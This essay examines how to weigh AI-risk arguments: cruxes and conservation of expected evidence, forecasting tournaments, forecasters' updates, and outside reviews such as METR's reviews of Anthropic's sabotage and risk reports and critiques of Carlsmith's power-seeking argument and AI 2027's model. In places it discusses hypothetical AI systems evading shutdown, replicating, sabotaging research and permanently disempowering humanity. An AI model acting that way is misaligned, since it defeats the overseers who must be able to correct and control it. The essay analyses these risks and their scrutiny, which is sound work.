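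Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons, and that seeing opponents' reasons improves people's impressions of them. In separate research, however, Stanley found that participants rated reasons for their own position more favourably, and that many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after considering reasons on both sides.

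Stating the other side's case may also affect the writer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments in which imagining an opponent's perspective could make people less receptive, because the arguments they produced appealed to the opponent's values instead of their own. Simply listing arguments for the other side seemed to make them more receptive. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants defend their own or the opposite side, in a debate or in writing, to test whether this would reduce hostility.

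None of these experiments measured whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. Brenner and colleagues' juror study did compare accuracy between people who read one side and people who read both, but the researchers supplied the second side's arguments, so the study can't show how well an opponent's restatement would work.

### A statement that both sides could correct

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. That November, three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

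The statement lists eleven points of agreement, often with each side's reservations. The first is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people. A note adds that the *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. The second is that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor add that their framework would then have failed, but that it might still be useful if strong AGI came more gradually. The statement also clarifies the title of *AI 2027*, which is easy to misread. The three authors thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible, but their median dates when they signed were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

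Scott Alexander's earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, for the AI Futures Project, had no such stage of correction. It quotes their essay accurately and at length, but they thought it misread them, so it did not satisfy Dennett's first rule. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. They answered that in the essay they had explicitly rejected a biological view of human ability and counted what people can do with their tools, including AI.

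The joint statement is still weaker evidence of mutual understanding than a passed Turing test, because each side could describe its own views. It is also selective by design. The signatories say that they disagree "wildly" about the long-term future, but most of the text is about what they share. They do disclose that the discussion grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Their agreement about the next few years therefore deserves more weight than if they had looked for common ground from the start.

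## What does a reader gain from "what would change my mind"?

When an author states what would change their mind, readers learn which observations the author thinks bear on the conclusion. If the statement includes numbers, readers can also work out how much the author's view should change when an observation fails to appear, and check later whether it changed that much. Few statements in AI risk writing are that precise. The forecasters with the best public records have mostly explained their changes of mind afterwards.

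### From falsifiability to cruxes

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. We can't use a theory that fits every possible observation to predict what we'll see. This standard is hard to apply to someone who gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, because that estimate is compatible with either outcome, but they can still say what would change it.

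Cruxes apply the same idea to disagreements. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, popularised an exercise called double crux, in which two people look for one claim that would change both their minds. Suppose one person thinks AI is dangerous because developers won't be able to tell when a system is deceiving them, and the other thinks it is safe because developers will be able to tell. The two can then talk about detecting deception instead of trading general arguments. An author who lists cruxes in an essay does half of this exercise, and readers still have to work out whether the same claims would change their own minds.

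### Why the absence of an event has to count

Suppose an author thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The author also thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an independent evaluator will report an AI system evading shutdown outside a test. Such a report would raise the author's estimate to 35 per cent. If no report appears, the estimate has to fall, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

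$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Here H is the catastrophe and E is the report. The first term is 0.25 × 35, or 8.75 percentage points. The second must be the other 11.25, and 11.25 divided by 0.75 is 15. So the author's estimate should drop to 15 per cent if 2028 ends without a report.

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. Authors often break it by promising to worry more if something happens without agreeing to worry less if it doesn't. An author who would go to 35 per cent after a report and stay at 20 without one should already be at about 24.

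Readers who start from a different estimate can use the same numbers, which imply that the author expects a report in 44 per cent of the cases where catastrophe is coming and 20 per cent of the cases where it isn't. A report therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 2.2, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.7. A reader who starts at 5 per cent and accepts those ratios should move to about 10 per cent after a report, or just under 4 per cent without one.

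From a "what would change my mind" statement, the reader learns which arguments matter to the author, but not which ones the author left out. If an essay has ten pages on the dangers of intelligence, but the author's only stated crux is whether evaluators will catch misbehaviour in time, the reader knows to look for evidence on evaluators.

### What makes a condition useful

A condition is useful if readers can check by a stated date whether it has been met, and if it has a reasonable chance of being met. The author should also say how far meeting it would move the estimate. The conditions below are invented for a single author whose starting estimate is 20 per cent.

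| Condition, by the end of 2028 | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator reports an AI evading shutdown outside a test | 25% | 35% | 15% | 7.5 points |
| An AI system deliberately kills a thousand people | 1% | 60% | 19.6% | 0.8 points |
| A new model beats today's best on a coding test | 95% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 1 point |

The second condition sounds the most dramatic, but the reader will probably learn almost nothing from it. It would also suit a one-sided writer, who could name it to seem open-minded with little risk of having to act on it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), call such events "red flags" when they would raise the estimate and "green flags" when they would lower it. They reserve "crux" for questions whose answers would change beliefs a lot on average, weighted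 by how likely each answer is.

Some conditions can never be met, such as a worried author's demand for proof that no AI system could ever be dangerous. Others would be met too late, as when a sceptic promises to take the risk seriously once an AI has overthrown a government. It also matters who decides whether a condition has been met. One question in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was whether experts chosen by the worried side would judge that there was an agreed theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims.

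It can also be unclear which way an event would change someone's mind. Most of the study's participants would have become more worried if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. A few of those already worried said they would be reassured, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch such behaviour early. An author who names an event should therefore say whether it would make them more or less worried, and why.

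### Risks with no decisive early test

A worried author may reply that this asks too much, because a system with bad aims might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so no early test could settle the matter. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu see this difficulty of testing as a fault in the case for risk.

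The reply is right that there may be no decisive test, but a test can still be informative. If good behaviour is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, then so is bad behaviour, and alarming incidents aren't evidence either. An author who cites incidents as evidence of risk therefore has to accept some reassurance from quiet years.

That reassurance may be slight. Suppose a serious incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year if the risk is high and a 2 per cent chance if it is low. One incident multiplies the odds of high risk by five, while one quiet year lowers them by only 8 per cent. If the years are independent, ten quiet years would more than halve the odds. An author can reasonably say that a calm 2027 would hardly change their estimate of the risk, but they should expect a calm decade to lower it considerably.

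Authors can also say what would change their minds about a single step in their argument, such as the claim that training a model to be honest in one setting makes it honest in others. If nothing observable in the next few years would change their estimate, they should say so. Readers would then know that the estimate rests on theory and that they will have to judge the theory.

### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

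In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were "concerned" experts and eleven were "sceptics", including nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in moderated video calls, and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030.

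At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 per cent. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Some of this small convergence came from events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the way governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4.

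The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows five of them. Each figure is a separate group median, so the rows don't balance as one person's estimates should.

| Question, by 2030 | Chance (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned estimate if yes, if no | Sceptics' estimate if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
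| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The first question reduced disagreement the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael rises to 30.5 per cent while Blake barely moves, so the gap between them widens. If evaluators don't, Yael falls to 19.4 per cent. The second outcome is more likely, so on average the gap should narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent.

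Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a strong crux with two imagined people, one who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and another who gives it 40 per cent. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives that growth a 1 per cent chance and the second 44 per cent. Once 2030 arrives, they will almost agree about the risk. The real participants also often disagreed about what would happen by 2030, but they mostly kept disagreeing about the risk even when asked to suppose that a given event had occurred.

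Conservation of expected evidence accounts for part of this. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, since a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1 per cent. The organisers add that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that they may have missed better questions. They doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

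The exercise was more successful at showing what kind of evidence each side responds to. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, whereas the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The two groups were also closer on the distant future than the headline figures suggest. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

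So a reader should not expect an author's list of near-term cruxes to explain most of the author's disagreement with critics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share persuasive arguments, also did not materially move either side. Outside AI, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports scholars' views on whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

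### What has happened since

Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030, but there are some early results. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred.

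The answer to the question about novel mathematics also appears to be yes, because in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field. Both groups had thought this unlikely by 2030. They had also said it would make very little difference to their estimates of catastrophe, so anyone who accepted their judgement in 2023 should not change their own estimate much because of it.

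There is less to report on the five alignment researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, one of the five, now sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That doesn't suggest he is reassured, but it doesn't answer the 2023 question, which was about his overall estimate for this century.

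### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

A stated condition is worth more if the author acts on it, but few authors leave a record that lets readers check. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, are exceptions. In January 2026, after several newspapers had misdescribed the pair's views, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed their past forecasts of the date by which there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). These forecasts are about timing and don't directly address how dangerous AGI would be.

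| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland gives a reason for most of the moves. In 2022 he moved his forecast ten years closer because he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved it two years further away, partly because of corrections to the project's timelines model, which a critic had publicly faulted. He admits that he has partly or wholly forgotten why he made two of his moves in 2024, which is a good argument for writing reasons down at the time.

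These reasons were given after the fact, so they don't show that either man had named his conditions in advance. *AI 2027* comes closer to doing so. It made dated predictions that could be checked against events, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo explained his later date partly by saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its grades for the scenario's predictions for 2025. By August, its forecasters judged that progress was roughly 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They choose the measures and grade themselves, but others can redo the grading because the predictions are public.

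Readers can also learn from the direction of a forecaster's updates. Someone who weighs evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move next. Lifland's date moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which could mean that AI kept surprising him or that he adjusted too little each time. Such a run is only a hint, because conservation of expected evidence applies strictly to probabilities, not median dates. The forecasts have since changed direction more than once, moving earlier again in April 2026 in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" These reversals make it less likely that either forecaster is just arguing for one side.

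### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's views moved much further and faster. In June 2025 he argued that AI models were hard to use for ordinary office work because they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he gave even odds that AI could prepare taxes from start to finish by 2028.

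That December, Patel set a plainer test in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Either models would soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, he wrote, or they wouldn't, "which means AGI is not imminent". He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Some people had told him that labs could first build an automated AI researcher and let it solve the problem, but he called this "super implausible".

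Patel (2026) accepted it eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He gives several reasons for the change, including evidence that AI is already speeding up work at the leading labs, but he calls the rapid growth of AI's abilities in mathematics "a really important update". He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have proved good at, where persistence and wide knowledge help and it is easy to check whether an idea works.

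Patel had partly given this reason in advance. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. He evidently saw the lack of discoveries as a mark against the models, so it was consistent to think better of them once they made some. But when he asked the question, he didn't give a date or say how much discoveries would change his view, and the test he set in December 2025 was about learning on the job.

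That test still hasn't been met. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded less than two weeks after the essay, he maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. But he no longer thinks models need those abilities before they can automate AI research. A reader who had used the December test as a guide to Patel's views would have been watching for the wrong event.

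Patel's change of mind can still be reasonable. Nobody can list every future reason in advance, and an author who ignored the mathematics because it wasn't on the list would be reasoning badly. Patel also says that he is defending a claim he didn't believe a couple of months before. But his case suggests that authors should name the steps in their argument along with the events they are waiting for. If he had written "AGI needs on-the-job learning, and automated researchers won't supply it", readers would have known that success at research-like work could also change his mind.

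Another disagreement will soon be tested. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November 2026 debate in which Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

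Readers can work out in advance how far a missed date should move a forecaster. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. If 2027 passes without it, and nothing else has changed, they should lower their estimate for the end of 2028 from 60 to 33 per cent. A forecaster who stayed at 60 would need to point to new evidence that made 2028 more likely.

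## What happens when critiques are published alongside the case?

A critique published with a case can show readers objections and evidence that the author would have left out. How much it corrects for the author's selection depends on who chose the critic, what the critic could see, and who could cut the critique before publication.

Critiques of AI risk writing come about in very different ways. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of a 2021 report by its employee Joe Carlsmith. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticise its risk reports. In 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed, unsolicited critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*.

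| | Carlsmith's report | Anthropic's risk reports | *AI 2027* timelines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the critic | The author's employer | The company | The critic |
| What the critic sees | The draft report | Unredacted text and some internal material | The published text and code |
| Who can cut the critique | Each reviewer can withhold it | The company | Only the critic |
| How the author replies | Inside the reviews | Mostly by revising the report | In a public response |
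| What changes | The author's estimate, later | The report, often before publication | The model, after publication |

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues in six steps that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true, and multiplied the six to get about 5 per cent. The reviewers, who included Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave probabilities too. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 21 superforecasters a very similar survey, again with funding from Open Philanthropy.

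| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced skills | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
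| This grows until humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 1% |

(The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2 per cent, not 1, because each is a separate group median.)

The breakdown lets a reader see where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three steps together a probability of 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's 21, but they gave the last three together about 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25. So they found it quite likely that people would have reason to build AI that is hard to make safe, and very unlikely that it would then take over. Lifland's disagreement is spread more evenly across the steps. His figure for each step is at most double Carlsmith's, but his total is six times as high.

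The full range was much wider. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002 per cent, and Nate Soares put it at more than 77 per cent. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and another dozen people would have had a different average, so these estimates aren't a poll of experts. But a reader who had seen only Carlsmith's 5 per cent might have assumed that anyone who followed his argument would reach a similar estimate.

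Carlsmith's page of reviews lists twelve, two of them anonymous. It also mentions an academic economist who wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. Readers therefore know they have twelve of thirteen reviews, a count most essays don't provide. They can't tell what the economist thought, but they are missing much less than if an author had commissioned thirty reviews and shown twelve.

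Some of the reviews include Carlsmith's responses, in blue, beside the comments they answer. He also explained why the superforecasters had moved him only somewhat towards their view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He had raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022, before he had their forecasts. Readers could therefore see that the superforecasters disagreed with him and how little weight he gave the disagreement.

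### An objection to the six steps

Soares and Lifland objected to the list of steps itself. Soares argued that people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability because it feels overconfident. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen, that hesitation lowers the overall estimate six times. If each step deserves 95 per cent but a cautious reader gives each only 80, the reader's overall estimate will be 26 per cent instead of 74.

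The bias reverses if the author instead lists what has to go right. A reader who gives 80 per cent to each of six conditions for survival will put the chance of survival at 26 per cent and the risk at 74. Soares thought a list of conditions for survival might be more natural, since disaster could come by many routes.

Lifland made a similar point using strategy board games, where players look for positions that make them fairly sure of winning. Carlsmith's steps prompt readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take over. Lifland wanted them to ask how the world could reach a state where nobody ever deploys a system that takes over. That is harder to achieve, because a single careless developer could deploy one.

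Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing obedient AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

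Readers would hardly notice this kind of selection on their own. Carlsmith had chosen a way of dividing up the question, not hidden an argument, so someone who searched his report for missing counterarguments would have been looking for the wrong thing. If Soares and Lifland are right, the correction also raises the estimated risk, whereas readers of an alarming report probably expect its critics to lower it.

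It is hard to tell how large the bias was. Good Judgment added a question about it to the superforecasters' survey, and also asked them separately about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, without the six steps. They gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. These figures imply at least a 2.4 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 1 per cent from the six steps. But the separate question allows another 130 years for a catastrophe to happen, so the gap may have nothing to do with how Carlsmith divided the argument.

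### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR sees far more than Carlsmith's reviewers did, but Anthropic has more control over what it publishes. In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR could read the passages Anthropic planned to redact. Anthropic (2025) gives two reasons for redacting text: it would help people misuse AI, or it would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public.

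METR judged the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of what they covered. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and changed parts of its report. A critic with only the public version could hardly have caught this.

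METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports Anthropic's conclusion but lists three significant and nine minor objections. METR had six significant and seventeen minor objections to an earlier draft, and Anthropic addressed many of them by revising it. The revisions improved the report, but they also make it harder for readers to judge how carefully Anthropic reasons, because readers see less of what was originally wrong.

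In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original version and one of the revised version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the original. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones, which an appendix lists in full. One was that Anthropic should have stated more clearly what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally as testable claims. In its summary, METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original.

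In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. But five had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to them, and four then agreed that it was unlikely, while one never directly answered.

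METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the miscounted answer as a significant fault in the original report. But the review anticipates Anthropic's correction, and its summary reports no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An appendix explains what happened, but anyone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had counted correctly all along.

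The survey also contains a small case of filtered evidence. Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave alarming answers, so nobody would have found out if other employees had misread the question and given a reassuring answer by mistake. METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It was more troubled that the most reassuring answer available was "less than 50 per cent", because even somebody who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have had to choose it.

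METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any report of the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Readers need both parts of this verdict, because "METR agrees with Anthropic" is true but leaves out that METR thought the case inadequate.

### What a veto does

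Anthropic had the power to stop METR from publishing its March and May reviews. METR reworded one objection in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR says the information it left out was not important to its main conclusions.

A published favourable review can still be as informative when the company can veto reviews as when it can't. Suppose one report in five has a serious flaw, and a reviewer catches four flaws in five and never raises a false alarm. A company sends a random half of its reports for review and vetoes every bad review. A published approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 per cent to about 5, just as it would without a veto, since the company has no reason to block good news. The veto makes reports without a published review less trustworthy, because some of them had a bad review that the company blocked. Their chance of a flaw is 31 per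 cent.

METR had some protection against this, because it could publicly disclose that it was reviewing a report before the review was finished. If no review had then been published, readers who knew about it could have drawn their own conclusions.

An approval is weaker evidence if the company can choose which review to publish. If it secretly hires five such reviewers, who make mistakes independently, and publishes only the most favourable review, the chance that an approved case has a flaw rises from 5 to 14 per cent.

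### When Anthropic invited its critics

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August without an external review. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) both point out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for one but had not.

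Anthropic printed a review by Claude, which had spent 24 minutes searching internal messages, documents and code. Claude first declared its conflict of interest. It found one section more reassuring than the full record justified, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an incident that was unusually informative about the model's behaviour. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them. A review by a model that the author built won't do much to reassure a suspicious reader, but specific criticisms that the author accepts are useful whoever makes them.

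The August report has now had some outside review. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of one section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. On 5 November, METR published a deeper review of the section on automated research.

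News outlets had covered the report long before then. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and most of the coverage in August led with that. The only criticisms available to readers who formed a view in August were Claude's.

A company can also influence the result by choosing which parts outsiders examine. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in August was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which neither METR review covers. The omission has an innocent explanation, since METR had said in May that it lacked expertise in that area. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biology. Still, a reader who hears that "METR reviewed the report" should ask which sections it covered.

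Waiting for reviewers can also make a report out of date. METR's first review took ten weeks, and Anthropic held its 2025 report until the review was ready. The August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz already thought that one-month gap was long. With another ten weeks' delay, the report might have described models that Anthropic had already replaced. A company that wants to publish promptly without picking the times that suit it could commit in advance to a date for the outside review, so that readers would notice if the review didn't appear.

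### Evidence that only the critic can see

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would study the private material and share their reasoned conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on a similarly deep investigation. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the redactions.

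The investigation also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Because "not yet twice" would be accurate for a figure of 1.2 as well as 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

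Readers could check very little of this. According to Brinsa, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The 2025 review also had redactions, but METR thought they took little away from the public's understanding. So METR's greater access made its critique better informed but harder to check.

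In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives the main reason this matters. Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

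Some people think Anthropic has already hired one. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company, but it is harder to exclude those who have friends there.

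METR is certainly not like the opponent in the economic models described earlier, who would reveal anything that hurt the other side. But it has published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, including the miscounted survey and the possibly crossed threshold, and these are some evidence of independence. Its repeated agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence of independence, because if the risk really was low, a friendly reviewer and a rigorous one would both have agreed.

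### A critic nobody invited

*AI 2027* came with a separate forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of the best human programmers much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters published their code. Two months later, in June 2025, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Part of the forecast extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its authors gave a large share of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the next 4.05 and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings has a finite total:

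$$5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50 \text{ months}$$

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within about four years, whether it starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. titotal objected that the forecast therefore depended very little on what AI could do at the start, and that the authors had not properly justified the curve.

In another part of the forecast, the authors described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but titotal found that the simulation did not use that curve. A graph they had circulated to illustrate the forecast did not come from the model. titotal also drew several other curves that fitted the same few data points and led to very different futures.

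Lifland and his colleagues replied in public. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and made corrections, but did not accept the overall verdict. They still thought there were good reasons to expect the doublings to speed up, and that a rough model was worth having because people must make plans about AI anyway. titotal thought a model this weak would give people unearned confidence. Lifland moved his AGI forecast back two years that July, to 2033, partly because of the corrections, so two years is a rough upper limit on how much the critique changed his forecast.

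Everything in the simulation was open to inspection, so titotal didn't need anyone to grant access. The authors apparently hadn't noticed the mismatches, so they could not have disclosed them in a section of considerations against the forecast. When a forecast is made with a computer, critics may therefore learn more from the published code than from any number of caveats. The code would help them much less with judgements the authors made in their heads, such as how likely the accelerating curve is.

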